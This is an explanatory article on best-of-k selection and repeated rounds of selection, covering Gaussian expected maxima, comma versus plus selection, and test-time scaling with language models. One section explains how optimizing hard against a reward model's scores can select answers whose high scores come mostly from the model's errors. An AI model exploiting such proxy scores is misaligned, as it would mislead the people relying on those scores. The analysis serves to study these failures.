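# Best-of-k selection in one round and over repeated rounds

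## One large sample or many small rounds

In best-of-k selection, a random process generates k options, a judge gives each one a numerical score, and the searcher keeps the highest scorer. Repeated selection does this in rounds, and each new batch consists of random changes to the last winner. Breeders have long used something like repeated selection, and engineers who search for better computer programs with language models use both methods. The two methods can generate and score the same number of options and still produce very different results. The size of the difference depends on a few assumptions about the scores.

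Suppose a cook who wants a better biscuit can bake 100 batches. One plan is to write 100 random recipes, have a panel taste them all, and keep the best. The other is to write ten random recipes, keep the winner, bake ten random variations on it (a little more butter, a shorter time in the oven), keep the best of those, and continue until there have been ten rounds.

Each recipe here is a *candidate*, or draw, which is one randomly generated option with a numerical *score*, in this case from the panel. The first plan is *best-of-k* with k = 100, because all the candidates come from one distribution and only the top scorer is kept. In the second plan, a *round* is one cycle of drawing k candidates and selecting among them, with k = 10, and the number of rounds, R, is also 10. *Re-centring* means generating the next round's candidates as random changes to the selected one, so the new recipes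 cluster around the last winner instead of around the cook's starting point. The *budget*, B, is the total number of candidates, so B = R × k, which is 100 under either plan.

People have run searches like this on real food. *Foundations of Real-Valued Evolutionary Algorithms* (Arnold, 2007) describes an experiment in which coffee experts matched a brand's target taste without their usual rules of thumb. Random steps produced five blends at a time, and the experts only picked the best. After 11 rounds, or about 55 blends, the taste was indistinguishable from the target, but the composition was very different from what the experts would have chosen. *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert* (Moitra and Sculley, 2017) reports 144 experiments on chocolate chip cookies, which led to much less sugar in California and to cayenne in Pittsburgh. The cookie experiments used a third kind of search,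 in which a statistical model uses the results so far to propose the next recipe, whereas both of the cook's plans keep only the winner.

The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins made the comparison famous in 1986 with a toy program. The target was a 28-character line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel", and the keyboard had 27 keys. A randomly typed line has about one chance in 10^40 of matching it. Dawkins's program started with a random line, copied it repeatedly with occasional errors, kept the copy closest to the target, and repeated the process from that copy. It matched the target in 43 rounds. Dawkins called typing each line from scratch single-step selection, and building on the best copy cumulative selection.

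### Mean, spread and tails

Suppose random recipes have a *mean*, or average, score of 50 points on the panel's 100-point scale. The *standard deviation* measures how far scores typically lie from the mean, and is the square root of the average squared distance from it. The *spread*, σ, is the standard deviation of the scores among one round's candidates. Suppose it is 10 points for the random recipes.

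The *Gaussian* curve, also known as the normal distribution or the bell curve, is the shape that scores tend towards when many small independent influences add up. Its great convenience is that the mean and the spread fix everything else about it. About 68% of the recipes would score between 40 and 60, about 95% between 30 and 70, and about 99.7% between 20 and 80. What matters for selection is the top end, where good recipes become rare very quickly:

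| Score of at least | Spreads above the mean | About one recipe in |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 6 |
| 70 | 2 | 44 |
| 80 | 3 | 740 |
| 90 | 4 | 32,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 3.5 million |

Going from a score of 60 to 70 makes the search about seven times as long, while going from 90 to 100 makes it about 110 times as long. Under the first plan, the winner's expected score (its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure) rises above the mean only in proportion to √(2 ln k). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this classical result in its analysis of best-of-k. For 100 recipes, the expected winner scores about 75.

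The far end of a distribution is its *tail*. The Gaussian tail is *light*, meaning that each equal step outwards cuts the chance of exceeding a score by a larger factor than the last. Here, a *heavy* tail is one where the chance of exceeding a score x falls only like a power of x, so doubling x always divides the chance by the same number, however large x already is. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, contrasts human heights with the populations of cities. Most adults are near 180 cm tall and nobody is ten times that, but New York has roughly 800 times the population of a town of 10,000. If the value of recipes were distributed like city populations, the hundredth random recipe might be worth more than the other 99 combined.

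The standard deviation σ is also a worse guide when the scores have heavy tails. According to the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, it combines variability near the centre with variability in the tails. This does no harm for a Gaussian, where either one determines the other. In a heavy-tailed batch, a single extreme score can account for most of σ, which then reveals little about the ordinary candidates.

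### The case for rounds

The argument that many small rounds beat one large sample rests on three premises:

1. Within a round, the candidates' scores follow a Gaussian curve.
2. The winner's measured score is its real score, and the winner passes all of it on to its successors.
3. The new candidates scatter around the winner's score with the same spread as in the round before.

Every round therefore adds the same expected gain, so the total expected gain is proportional to the number of rounds. The first premise determines the size of the gain in each round, and the other two ensure that it is the same in every round.

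The best of ten Gaussian draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is 15.4 points for the cook's biscuits. Ten such rounds would add 154 points, compared with about 25 for choosing the best of 100 in one round. The ten rounds would therefore raise the expected score from 50 to 204, which is impossible because the scale stops at 100.

The arithmetic is correct, so at least one premise must fail for biscuits by the fourth round. The panel may have been hungry when it tasted the winner, in which case part of the score was luck that the variations won't inherit. A few recipes may be much better than a Gaussian would allow for. Or the recipe may get so good that almost any change makes it worse.

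Dawkins's published run shows the last problem on a small scale. The lines he printed have 3 correct characters in round 1, 11 in round 10 and 20 in round 20, a gain of close to one character a round, as the argument implies. Progress then slows, with 24 correct in round 30 and 27 in round 40, and the last character takes three more rounds. Once 27 of the 28 characters are correct, a copying error can help at only one position and does damage anywhere else. Dawkins had also built his score to measure resemblance to a known answer, so every correct letter counted from the start, whereas a cook has no guarantee that each correct change will count.

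Each premise therefore needs its own test, and each gets one below.

### Replacing the parent or keeping it

The cook's second plan doesn't specify what to do if all ten variations turn out worse than the recipe they came from, their *parent*. The cook can continue from the best of the ten anyway, or keep the parent and try ten more variations of it.

In comma selection, the best new candidate always replaces its parent, even when it is worse. In plus selection, the search keeps the best candidate found so far, called the *incumbent*, until a new one beats it. These names come from the notation (1, λ) and (1 + λ) in evolutionary computation, where λ is the symbol for k. Keeping the incumbent is also called elitism.

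Arnold analyses both replacement and keeping the incumbent on an endless even slope, where a candidate's score is just its position. The difference is greatest with one new candidate per round. Under replacement, the search then moves up and down at random and gains nothing on average. A search that keeps the incumbent rejects the worse half of its candidates and gains about 0.8σ on each of the others, for an average of 0.4σ a round. With ten candidates per round, the difference almost disappears, because each candidate has an even chance of beating its parent and all ten fail to do so in only one round in 1,024. As long as the three premises hold and k is not tiny, the choice hardly affects the total gain.

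Keeping the current recipe as an option matters when none of the variations improves on it. Suppose the recipe is already so good that 99 variations in 100 make it worse. A round of ten variations will then include an improvement roughly one time in ten. In the other nine rounds, a cook who keeps the current recipe makes no progress, while a cook who replaces it ends up with a worse one.

That is a good reason to keep the incumbent when improvements are rare, and some recent work with language models does so. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) have a language model propose N edits to the best program found so far. They run each edited program once and switch to the best of them if it scores at least as high as the incumbent, accepting ties for the sake of variety. They compare this with repeated sampling, in which every edit starts from the original program,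 so the whole budget goes into one large best-of-k. They also compare 64 edits per round with 512 edits per round and an eighth as many rounds. The total number of model outputs is the same throughout, so this is nearly the cook's dilemma with programs in place of recipes.

Their rule is relevant to the second premise because the search never reruns the incumbent and only compares new programs with the incumbent's recorded score. Some programs contain randomness, so their scores can vary between runs. A program that scores high by chance keeps its place until another program beats that score, whereas under replacement it would lose its place after one round.

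Keeping the incumbent can also trap a search. *Plus Strategies are Exponentially Slower for Planted Optima of Random Height* (Lengler, Schiller and Sieberling, 2024) studies strings of n zeros and ones. The score is the number of ones, except that a small random fraction of strings carry a bonus of random size. A search that keeps its incumbent gets stuck on a bonus string. Before it finds a string with enough extra ones to escape, it will probably move to one with a slightly bigger bonus. That string is usually further from the goal of all ones, and escaping from it is harder. For bonuses with a Gaussian or an exponential distribution, the time to get near the goal grows faster than any power of n. A search that replaces its incumbent every round gets there in a time proportional to n log n, given a suitable number of draws per round. The bonuses are permanent features of the strings, so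 measuring the incumbent again would give the same score.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to other problems. Earlier work on the same puzzle, with bonuses all of one size, found that keeping the incumbent could never slow the search by more than a factor of about n log n. *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima* (2020) analysed another test problem and found no realistic settings at which replacement did better. Practice also differs between fields. CMA-ES, a widely used method for tuning numerical settings, discards its parents by default. *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026) offers elitism as an option that helps the search converge on a nearby optimum, but notes that researchers in this area generally avoid it because the search explores more without it.

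### When the score is a stand-in

The choice between one large sample and many small rounds affects how far a search can push a score, and the score is often an imperfect substitute for what the searcher wants. A tasting panel's scores, for example, stand in for customers' preferences. When a language model writes several answers to a question, a second model, called a reward model, often scores them to pick the one to show, and its score stands in for whether the answer is right.

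Best-of-k selection depends heavily on how accurate such a stand-in is among the highest-scoring candidates. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) note in *Whether or Where?* that with 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of the score distribution about half the time. A reward model can be accurate on average and still be wrong in that top 1%. In one of their tests, a reward model chose among up to 256 answers to each mathematics problem without being given the questions. The share of correct choices peaked at best-of-4 and was about six percentage points lower at best-of-256. When the same reward model was also given the questions, there was no statistically supported fall.

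They also work out when this should happen, assuming that true quality has a ceiling and that the score equals true quality plus an independent error. If the errors are Gaussian, a larger sample keeps improving the winner's true quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the highest scores eventually come almost entirely from error as the sample grows, and the winner's true quality falls back to that of a random pick. Such failures were rare in the existing collections of model answers they examined, and all occurred in code generation.

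Their analysis covers a single round. If gains do add up across rounds, repeated selection reaches scores too high to appear in any single sample of practical size, and so reaches candidates unlike any on which the stand-in has been tested. For example, a panel that mistakes sweetness for quality will pick a rather sweet biscuit from 100 random recipes. Over ten rounds of ten recipes, it can reach one far sweeter than any of those 100.

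## The expected best of k Gaussian draws

The best of the cook's ten random recipes is expected to beat the average recipe by 1.54 standard deviations, and the best of 100 by about 2.5. These multipliers are values of c_k, the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1). For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected maximum is μ + c_k σ. There is no simple exact formula for c_k that covers every k, but a short proof shows that it is never more than √(2 ln k), and the shape of the Gaussian tail explains why it gets close to this bound as k grows.

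### The upper bound

Let X₁, X₂, …, X_k be the deviations of the k scores from their mean. Each is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Let M be the largest of them, and write E[…] for an expected value. The proof uses exp(tM), or e raised to the power tM, for any positive number t. Exponentials of Gaussian variables have simple expected values, which makes them easier to work with than M itself.

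1. exp(t E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)]. This is Jensen's inequality. The exponential curves upwards, and for any such function, the value at the average is at most the average of the values.
2. E[exp(tM)] ≤ E[exp(tX₁)] + … + E[exp(tX_k)]. M is one of the X's, so exp(tM) is one of the terms in the sum, and all the other terms are positive.
3. E[exp(tX₁)] = exp(t²σ²/2), a standard property of the Gaussian, and the same holds for every other candidate. The sum in line 2 is therefore k exp(t²σ²/2).
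4. E[M] ≤ (ln k)/t + tσ²/2. This follows from taking logarithms and dividing by t.
5. E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln k). Line 4 holds for every positive t, and t = √(2 ln k)/σ makes its right-hand side as small as possible.

Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, notes that the candidates need not be independent. Line 2 uses the fact that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, which holds however closely the terms are related. The same upper bound therefore applies to a hundred recipes whether they come from one cookbook or are unrelated.

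### How close the best candidate gets

The upper bound has the right leading order because of how the Gaussian tail falls. For large x, a standard Gaussian draw exceeds x with probability roughly φ(x)/x, where φ(x) = exp(−x²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the bell curve. The exponential factor dominates, so the value that a draw exceeds with probability 1/k roughly satisfies exp(−x²/2) = 1/k, which gives x = √(2 ln k).

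The expected number of candidates that score above √(2 ln k) is about 1/√(4π ln k), which shrinks slowly towards zero as k grows. For k = 100, the expected number is 0.12. At a slightly lower score, (1 − ε)√(2 ln k), the expected number grows without limit, roughly like k^(2ε − ε²). If the candidates are independent, the chance that none of them reaches this lower score falls to zero, so the ratio of c_k to √(2 ln k) tends to 1. This half of the argument needs independence because, if all 100 candidates are copies of one recipe, the best of them is no better than any other.

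The approach is very slow, though. With a million candidates, the expected number above 90% of the bound is still only about 1.1.

A better estimate keeps the parts of the tail formula that the rough argument drops. Setting the expected number above x to exactly one means k φ(x)/x = 1, or, after taking logarithms,

x²/2 + ln x + ½ ln(2π) = ln k.

Without the second and third terms, x is √(2 ln k) again. With them, x has to be slightly smaller, and to a good approximation

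x ≈ √(2 ln k) − (ln ln k + ln 4π)/(2√(2 ln k)).

For k = 100 the correction is 0.67, which lowers the estimate from 3.03 to 2.37. This is a little below the true expected maximum of 2.51, because the winner's score lands far above its typical value more often than far below it.

The lopsided shape is the *Gumbel distribution*, and it has a simple origin. Start at the score x that one candidate on average exceeds, and move up by y/√(2 ln k). The expected number of candidates above the new score drops from 1 to about e^(−y). When many independent candidates each have a tiny chance of passing a mark, the chance that none does is e raised to minus the expected number that do. So the chance that the winner stays below the new score is about exp(−e^(−y)), which is the Gumbel formula. Its average is at y = 0.577, a number known as Euler's constant, so the expected winner is about 0.577/√(2 ln k)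 above x. For k = 100 this gives 2.56. (For heavy-tailed scores the limit is a different curve, and the maximum grows like a power of k.)

The winner's score also becomes more predictable as k grows, because of the division by √(2 ln k). *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for the standard deviation of the best score, which is 0.59 spreads for ten candidates, 0.43 for 100 and 0.25 for a million. The cook's best of 100 recipes should therefore score 75, give or take about 4 points.

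### Exact values

Numerical integration gives c_k to any accuracy. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists it for every k from 2 to 200, and DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, give values for samples of up to a billion. The last column below shows an approximation they recommend, the score that a single candidate exceeds with probability 0.56/k. The best of k is therefore about as good as a candidate that turns up once in 1.78k draws.

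| k | c_k | √(2 ln k) | √(2 ln k) is too high by | One-in-1.78k score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 109% | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 39% | 1.59 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 21% | 2.54 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 15% | 3.26 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 11% | 3.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 8% | 4.87 |

DasGupta and colleagues argue against using √(2 ln k) as an estimate unless k is "fantastically large". Even with a billion candidates, the estimate is about 6% too high.

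The error is worst for small k, so it affects the choice between repeated rounds and one large sample. If every round adds the same gain, ten rounds of ten candidates achieve 6.1 times the gain of one round of 100. Using √(2 ln k) in place of c_k gives a ratio of 7.1, which overstates the advantage of small rounds. The simple formula is still fine for seeing how the gain grows with k.

### What another candidate is worth

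The slope of √(2 ln k) against ln k is 1/√(2 ln k). Doubling k raises ln k by ln 2, so it adds about ln 2/√(2 ln k) standard deviations, which is 0.32 at k = 10 and 0.23 at k = 100. The exact gains are slightly larger, 0.33 from 10 to 20 and 0.24 from 100 to 200, because the gap between c_k and the bound slowly shrinks.

Each additional standard deviation of improvement requires multiplying the sample size by a larger factor. Let m = √(2 ln k). To gain one more standard deviation, the searcher needs a new sample size k′ with √(2 ln k′) = m + 1. Squaring and halving gives ln k′ = ln k + m + ½, so the sample has to grow by a factor of e^(m + ½). This factor is about 14 when starting from ten candidates, 34 from 100 and over 300 from a million.

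These factors are somewhat too high at practical sizes. By the exact values, a cook who has tried 10 recipes needs 109 in total to gain another 10 points, or 11 times as many. A cook who has tried 100 needs about 2,600, or 26 times as many.

Over the range of k that most people can use in practice, the expected maximum grows almost logarithmically. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* fits 0.66 + 0.40 ln k to the exact values from k = 2 to 300, and the fit explains 99% of the variation. Under this fit, each doubling of k adds about 0.27 standard deviations. The fit is poor at k = 2, where it gives 0.93 instead of 0.56, and it would eventually overshoot because each doubling actually adds less than the one before.

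Whether to draw another candidate depends on whether the expected gain is worth the effort. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes the same trade-off for language models, where each extra answer takes computing time. Suppose the cook would give up 0.1 points of score to avoid baking and tasting one more batch. With a spread of 10 points, the 40th batch raises the winner's expected score by 0.102 points and the 41st by 0.099, so the cook should plan on 40. If a batch took only a tenth as much effort, the cook should plan on a few hundred. Large samples make sense when each candidate takes very little effort, and Gui and colleagues similarly advise pursuing these slow gains in language models only when samples are easy to produce.

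### Correlated candidates

The same chance factor often affects several candidates at once. If the cook's oven runs hot on the day of the tasting, for example, every biscuit turns out worse. In the simplest model, every pair of candidates' scores has the same correlation, ρ, which is 0 when the scores are unrelated and 1 when they always move together.

For positive ρ, each standardised score can then be split into two independent parts:

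score of candidate i = √ρ × (shared luck) + √(1 − ρ) × (own luck of candidate i).

The shared luck and each candidate's own luck are both standard Gaussians. The shared part is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect who wins, and its average is zero. The expected gain therefore comes only from the candidates' own luck and is √(1 − ρ) c_k σ. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to get this and the maximum's other moments from the independent case. *The graph alignment problem* uses the same split between shared and individual luck in one of its proofs.

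Suppose differences between recipes have a standard deviation of 8 points and the oven adds a shared error with a standard deviation of 6. Variances add, so a single recipe's score has a standard deviation of √(64 + 36) = 10, and the correlation between any two is 36/100 = 0.36. The factor √(1 − ρ) is 0.8. The best of 100 recipes then has an expected score of 50 + 0.8 × 2.51 × 10 ≈ 70, compared with 75 for independent recipes. The best of about 28 independent recipes would have the same expected score of 70.

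The σ in √(1 − ρ) c_k σ is the standard deviation of one recipe's score over repeats of the whole experiment, each with a new oven error. The spread within one round is only 8 points, because all the recipes in it share the same oven error. If the cook uses this smaller spread as σ, multiplying by √(1 − ρ) corrects for the shared error twice.

Negative correlation raises the expected maximum, because a bad score for one candidate makes a good score for another more likely, but the gain is small unless there are few candidates. If every pair has the same correlation, the lowest possible correlation is −1/(k − 1), which multiplies the expected maximum by √(k/(k − 1)) compared with independent draws. Mulgund (2026), in *Stochastic Domination of Gaussian Maxima*, proved that no other pattern of correlations does better, which settled a conjecture about the geometry of simplexes. The largest possible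 gain is therefore 41% with two candidates, 5% with ten and 0.5% with 100. This limit applies when the spread of each candidate's score, σ, stays fixed. A method that makes candidates more varied may also increase σ, and the gain from a larger σ has no such limit.

### Predicting the best of many language-model answers

If rewards were exactly Gaussian, a searcher could predict the best reward in a large batch by measuring the mean and spread of a small trial batch and looking up c_k. But rewards for language-model answers often follow a mixture of distributions. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, had a model write 1,024 answers to each of nine school mathematics problems and plotted the scores from a reward model. The scores formed two overlapping bell curves with different means and spreads. Faria and Smith suspect this happens because reward models learn by separating preferred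 answers from rejected ones.

When rewards come from a mixture of Gaussians, the widest component supplies nearly all the best candidates once k is large enough, even if few candidates belong to it. The number of candidates from that component then replaces k in estimating the expected best. Suppose 90% of answers have rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 10% have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Among 1,000 answers, about 100 come from the wider component, and the expected best of those is 2 × 2.51 ≈ 5.0. The expected best of the other 900 is about 3.2. Treating all 1,000 rewards as one Gaussian with the overall standard deviation of 1.14 would predict 1.14 × 3.24 ≈ 3.7, which is much too low.

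The wide component may also be the wrong one to draw from. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had higher average rewards, but incorrect answers often had a larger spread. In that case, as k grows, the best-of-k winner's chance of being correct first rises and then falls.

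Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point by finding where the two groups' expected maxima meet, using √(2 ln k) in place of the exact c_k for both. If correct answers average one point higher, with a spread of 1 against 1.4 for incorrect ones, the maxima meet when c_k is 2.5. √(2 ln k) reaches 2.5 at 23 answers, which is their estimate, but the exact c_k reaches it at about 98 answers from each group. The share of correct winners starts to fall before the maxima meet, so the exact meeting point isn't the best sample size either. They offer their formula only as a rough scale, though it agreed well with the best sample size in their simulations.

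When a distribution is not Gaussian overall, a Gaussian can still be fitted to its upper tail alone, as Li, Qian and Mou (2026) do in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*. They took two partial answers to a problem from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, and had a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, complete each one 5,000 times. A Gaussian fitted to all the rewards had an R² of 0.985 for one partial answer and 0.971 for the other, where 1 is a perfect fit. Fitting only the top 20% raised these to 0.996 and 0.999. They judged the fit by eye for nine more partial answers. The main body of the rewards was often skewed or had several peaks, but the upper tail looked Gaussian each time.

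This is decent evidence for a Gaussian tail, but weaker than it looks from the R² values. Those R² values come from plotting the sorted rewards against the values that a Gaussian would produce. Both lists increase, so even a mediocre fit gets a high R². The few highest rewards matter most for best-of-k but have little effect on R².

To predict the best of k, Li and colleagues draw a trial batch, keep the top tenth of its rewards, and find the Gaussian whose top tenth has the same mean and variance. They then add c_k times the fitted standard deviation to the fitted mean. If the tail really is Gaussian, the error is at most proportional to √(ln k) divided by the square root of the batch size, plus a term that quickly becomes negligible. Predicting the best of 10,000 instead of the best of 100 therefore raises the error bound by only about 40%. Halving the bound takes a trial batch four times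 as large.

The paper's main experiments test these predictions indirectly, by using them to guide a search limited to 1,000 answers per problem. The model first writes 65 complete answers, and the search keeps the openings (the first 100 tokens, or word fragments) of the eight with the highest rewards. The model then completes each opening 65 times. The search predicts which opening has the best potential, and the model generates the remaining answers from that one. Over the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the selected answers' rewards totaled 120.2 for the small model, compared with 92.9 for plain best-of-1,000. For the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the totals were 256.0 and 247.1.

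The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The paper also gives 337.9 as the plain best-of-1,000 total for the larger model on the same test. For the small model, it reports 119.8 with 700 plain draws, well above its figure for 1,000. A separate comparison supports using the tail. With 500 draws, choosing openings by predicted maximum gave a total of 91.2, compared with 61.5 when choosing by average reward. All of these totals are reward-model scores, so they don't measure how many answers were correct.

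The method extrapolates to the best of 1,000 rewards from the top tenth of 65, which is only six or seven numbers. A batch of 65 has a 94% chance of containing nothing from the top 0.1% of answers, whereas a sample of 1,000 probably contains at least one. Gui and colleagues make the same point about the winner's true quality, and warn against extending a rising curve beyond the number of answers already collected. Li and colleagues can extrapolate further only by assuming the shape of the tail in advance.

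Mixtures can break that assumption too. The method treats the tail as the top of one full Gaussian, but the wide group in the earlier example contains only 10% of the answers. Even with unlimited trial data, the fit would predict 4.5 for the best of 1,000, which is closer to the true value of 5.0 than the 3.7 from fitting all the data, but still too low.

Part of the search's advantage comes from selecting in two stages, not from predicting the tail. Suppose the average reward varies between openings with a spread of σ₀, and completions of the same opening vary around its average with a spread of σ₁. Complete answers written from scratch then have a spread of √(σ₀² + σ₁²), and plain best-of-k gains c_k times that. A searcher who could identify the best of k openings and then keep the best of k completions of it would gain c_k(σ₀ + σ₁), which is 41% more than plain best-of-k if the two spreads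 are equal. This takes at least twice as many draws, but doubling a single sample from 1,000 to 2,000 draws would add only about 6%.

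## Gains when each round starts from the last winner

The *line model* is a simple model of repeated rounds from the theory of evolution strategies, the family of search methods that includes comma and plus selection. It is the endless even slope described earlier, where a candidate's score is its position. Each round makes k new candidates by adding random Gaussian changes with mean zero and standard deviation σ to the parent, and the best new candidate becomes the next parent.

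Let M₁ be the largest of the k standard Gaussian draws in round 1, M₂ the largest in round 2, and so on. After R rounds, the parent has moved by

σ(M₁ + M₂ + … + M_R).

Each of these maxima has expected value c_k, so the expected total gain is R c_k σ. Arnold calls c_k the *progress coefficient* because it converts the size of the random changes into progress per round.

For ten rounds of ten draws, the expected total gain is 15.4σ. The best of ten draws has a standard deviation of 0.59σ. The rounds' gains are independent, so their variances add, and the total has a standard deviation of √10 × 0.59σ, or about 1.9σ. The cook's ten rounds should add 154 points, give or take 19. Even a run three standard deviations below expectation gains nearly 10σ, about four times the average gain from the best of 100 recipes.

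The line model also applies to a recipe with any number of ingredients if the score is a weighted sum of their amounts. Gaussian changes to the ingredients then produce a Gaussian change in the score, because a weighted sum of Gaussian changes is itself Gaussian. The spread of that change is the same for every parent recipe and is the σ in the line model.

*Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima* (2026) proves a version of this for strategies that move to a weighted average of each round's best candidates. On a linear function, the expected move is the same in every round and points straight along the slope. The proof also relies on this fact for curved functions, because selection works almost as it would on a straight slope when the optimum is far away relative to the size of the changes. The linear law holds for a fixed σ, but the same lemma shows that a strategy that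 tunes its own step size tends to lengthen its steps on a slope, so its gains would accelerate.

### Splitting a budget of 1,000 draws

With a fixed budget, more rounds mean fewer draws per round, but c_k falls much more slowly than k. The table gives the expected gain from 1,000 draws in the line model.

| Rounds × draws per round | Winner replaces parent | Incumbent kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1,000 | 3.2σ | 3.2σ |
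| 10 × 100 | 25σ | 25σ |
| 100 × 10 | 154σ | 154σ |
| 200 × 5 | 233σ | 234σ |
| 500 × 2 | 282σ | 341σ |
| 1,000 × 1 | 0 | 399σ |

The best plan is to make one change at a time and keep it if it helps. Each draw gains σz if z is positive and gains nothing otherwise, where z is a standard Gaussian variable with density φ. The expected gain per draw is therefore σ times the integral of zφ(z) from zero to infinity. The derivative of −φ(z) is zφ(z), so the integral equals φ(0) = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. A thousand draws gain 399σ on average, or 123 times as much as a single round of 1,000.

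Drawing one candidate per round does so well because the incumbent has already been scored. Under replacement, two new candidates compete only with each other, and both must be scored. When the incumbent is kept, one new candidate is enough for a comparison. Drawing two candidates per round and keeping the incumbent gains 0.68σ per round, but only 0.34σ per draw, because the second candidate starts from the old parent even when the first has already beaten it.

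Under replacement, rounds of two and rounds of three tie exactly for the best gain per draw. If you list the larger of each possible pair among three draws, the highest draw appears twice and the middle draw once. The middle draw is zero on average by symmetry, so 3c₂ = 2c₃, and dividing by 6 gives c₂/2 = c₃/3. Sarwate (2009) derives c₂ = 1/√π ≈ 0.564 in an online discussion, so the gain per draw is 0.282σ in both cases. It falls to 0.257σ with four draws per round and 0.154σ with ten.

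Arnold notes that in the line model, progress also slows if any candidate except the best becomes a parent. The second-best of ten draws averages only 1.00 standard deviations above the mean, according to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, so a cook who blended the top two of ten recipes each round would gain 1.27σ instead of 1.54σ. Using only the winner may not be best when the scores contain measurement errors.

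Searches with language models don't reproduce the table's large ratios. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) split 256 steps of program improvement into 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 independent chains and kept the best final result. On ten engineering tasks, the average score, as a share of the best observed, was 1.00 for one chain, 0.99 for two and for four, 0.97 for eight and 0.91 for 16. In the line model, one chain of 256 single draws gains 102σ, while the best of 16 chains of 16 gains only about 11σ. These figures aren't directly comparable, because *Frontier-Eng* reports scores and the line model gives gains from the starting point. But the frequency of improvements in *Frontier-Eng* also fell during a run, roughly in proportion to one over the number of steps so far, whereas in the line model improvements arrive at a constant rate.

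*Evolution or Illusion* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested three search strategies on five tasks, with many combinations of starting runs and steps per run. The best way to split a fixed budget between runs and steps depended on the strategy, the task and the size of the budget. On one task, the best number of steps per run was well below the usual setting, and the rest of the budget would have been better used on new runs. One long chain is therefore not always the best plan, although it is in the line model.

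Researchers can also overstate the benefit of rounds by choosing the split after seeing the results. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) measures this benefit as the gap between plain best-of-N and the best split found at the same budget. A searcher who must choose the split in advance can at most match that gain and will usually gain less.

### Rounds that take time

The table shows the number of draws, not the time they take. A cook with one oven has to bake the recipes one after another anyway, so she loses nothing by tasting each before writing the next. A cook with ten ovens can bake ten recipes in the time it takes to bake one, so baking them one at a time would waste nine ovens.

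*Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) describes how this issue arose in the field's early history. In 1964, students at the Technical University of Berlin began experimenting with a jointed plate in a wind tunnel. They changed all the settings slightly at random and went back to the old ones if the result was worse, which is a search with an incumbent and one draw per round. Schwefel later proposed making many candidates per round. Critics objected that this delays selection until the whole batch is ready, and they were right if efficiency is measured by the number of draws. One motive for using batches was that a computer with many processors could evaluate all the candidates at the same time, but almost no expert in the 1970s expected such machines to be on sale before the end of the century.

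If every round takes an hour regardless of its size, speed depends on the gain per round. One oven gains 0.40σ an hour, ten ovens gain 1.54σ, 100 gain 2.51σ and 1,000 gain 3.24σ. A thousand ovens are therefore only eight times as fast as one. In the line model, parallel draws save time but require many more draws for the same gain.

The same trade-off appears in a test problem with a finite goal. *Offspring Population Size Matters when Comparing Evolutionary Algorithms with Self-Adjusting Mutation Rates* (2019) ran several algorithms 100 times each on strings of zeros and ones, where the score is the number of ones. Larger rounds always raised the average number of draws needed to reach all ones but reduced the number of rounds.

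Most searches fall between these two extremes, because each round takes some fixed effort as well as effort for each draw. If the fixed effort equals that of h draws, a round gains c_k σ for the effort of h + k draws, so the best k maximises c_k/(h + k). If gathering the panel takes as much effort as baking and tasting ten batches, the cook should make seven variations per round. If it takes as much effort as 100 batches, the best number is 27. Multiplying the fixed effort by ten raises the best number of draws only about fourfold, because c_k grows so slowly.

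Rounds also waste time when some draws take longer than others, because every processor has to wait for the slowest draw. *AGAR* (2026), a system in which language models improve programs, avoids this by not using rounds. It keeps a fixed number of attempts running, scores each one as it finishes and immediately starts another. The median attempt took 269 seconds on the fastest task and 1,007 seconds on the slowest, and an unusually slow attempt could take several times the median. Without rounds, a slow attempt holds up one processor instead of all of them. The draws are still less productive than in a strict one-at-a-time search, because each starts before the results of the others still running are known.

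### When most changes do harm

So far we have assumed that a random change is as likely to help as to hurt. This is reasonable for a mediocre recipe, but most random changes to a good one make it worse. Let δ be the average loss from a change, measured in spreads. A new candidate's score is then the parent's score plus a Gaussian with mean −δσ and standard deviation σ.

Under replacement, the loss lowers every candidate's expected score by the same amount, so the gain per round becomes (c_k − δ)σ. The search moves backwards on average when c_k is less than δ. Moving forwards takes at least four draws per round for δ = 1, 28 for δ = 2, and about 440 for δ = 3.

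A search that keeps its incumbent can't move backwards. With one draw at a time, it gains only when the standard Gaussian part of the change, z, exceeds δ, and it then gains z − δ spreads. The expected gain per draw, in units of σ, is the integral of (z − δ)φ(z) from δ to infinity, which has two parts:

1. The integral of zφ(z) from δ to infinity is φ(δ), again because the derivative of −φ(z) is zφ(z).
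2. The integral of δφ(z) over the same range is δ(1 − Φ(δ)), where Φ(δ) is the chance that a standard Gaussian draw falls below δ.

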